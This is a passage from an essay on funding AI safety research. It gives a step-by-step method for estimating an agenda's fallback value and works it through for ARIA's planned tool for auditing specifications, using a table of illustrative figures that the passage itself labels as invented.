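1. Name the other user. This should be a specific organisation or group, with an account of what it uses now and what it would gain by switching. If nobody can name one, the value is zero until somebody does.
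2. Estimate replaceability. Someone outside the project should find out who else is building the component and when they are likely to finish.
3. Judge the value after the agenda has failed. List the likely causes of failure and ask what each would do to the other user's demand.
4. Subtract harm, including any speeding up of dangerous capabilities.
5. Report the result separately from the full payoff, with a range and a note of who benefits.

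Estimating an agenda's fallback value separately from its chance of success is useful because fallback value is easier to check. Any figure for the chance that an agenda makes superhuman AI safe is close to a guess, and no one will be able to check it for years. But a forecast that 12 companies will use a proof tool by 2029 can be checked in 2029, so funders who keep the figures separate can learn how good their forecasts of fallback value are. Separate figures also let a safety donor ignore benefits that another funder would count.

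ARIA's planned tool for auditing specifications is a good test case for this. Its other users would be teams that verify software with AI, including ARIA's own blue teams. The numbers below are invented, except for the replaceability of about a half, which is the earlier guess for this kind of tool.

| Step | Assumption | Value so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | 40 projects each save £100,000 a year for two years | £8m |
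| Chance that they adopt it | 30% | £2.4m |
| Replaceability | 0.5 | £1.2m |
| Cause of failure | In a quarter of failures, the tool is useful for only six months | £0.98m |
| Harm | £0.2m | £0.78m |
| Chance that the tool is finished and the agenda fails | 50% | £0.39m |

The 30% is somewhat above the earlier best guess for reuse in another field, because this tool has users who already need something like it. Accounting for why the agenda failed reduces the value only a little. If rival developers never agree on gatekeepers, or if nobody can model a power grid well enough, software teams will still have specifications to check. The tool would lose most of its value only if general-purpose AI became good enough to do the auditing without it, a case that has a quarter of the weight in the table. The replaceability figure must cover only rival tools, because including that case would subtract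 the same loss twice.

The harm estimate is the hardest entry to defend. Better specifications would help AI companies write better training tasks, and £0.2 million is a placeholder for a funder's own estimate of the harm from that. Someone who considers faster AI progress very dangerous could easily choose a figure that makes the total negative.

If the chance of adoption is 10% and replaceability is 0.8, the fallback value is about zero. At 40% and 0.3, it is about £0.8 million. The funder would therefore report a fallback value of £0.4 million, with a range from zero to £0.8 million, mostly for companies and public bodies that verify software. If the tool costs £3 million to build, the fallback value covers about an eighth of the cost. The gatekeeper plan or some other large benefit has to justify the rest.

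ARIA will soon be able to replace the 30% adoption figure with evidence. Its blue teams all have to check specifications, and they can choose their own tools. If most of them pick ARIA's auditing tool, 30% is too low. If ARIA offers the tool free to these teams, which it also funds, and they still use something else, the figure should be close to zero.
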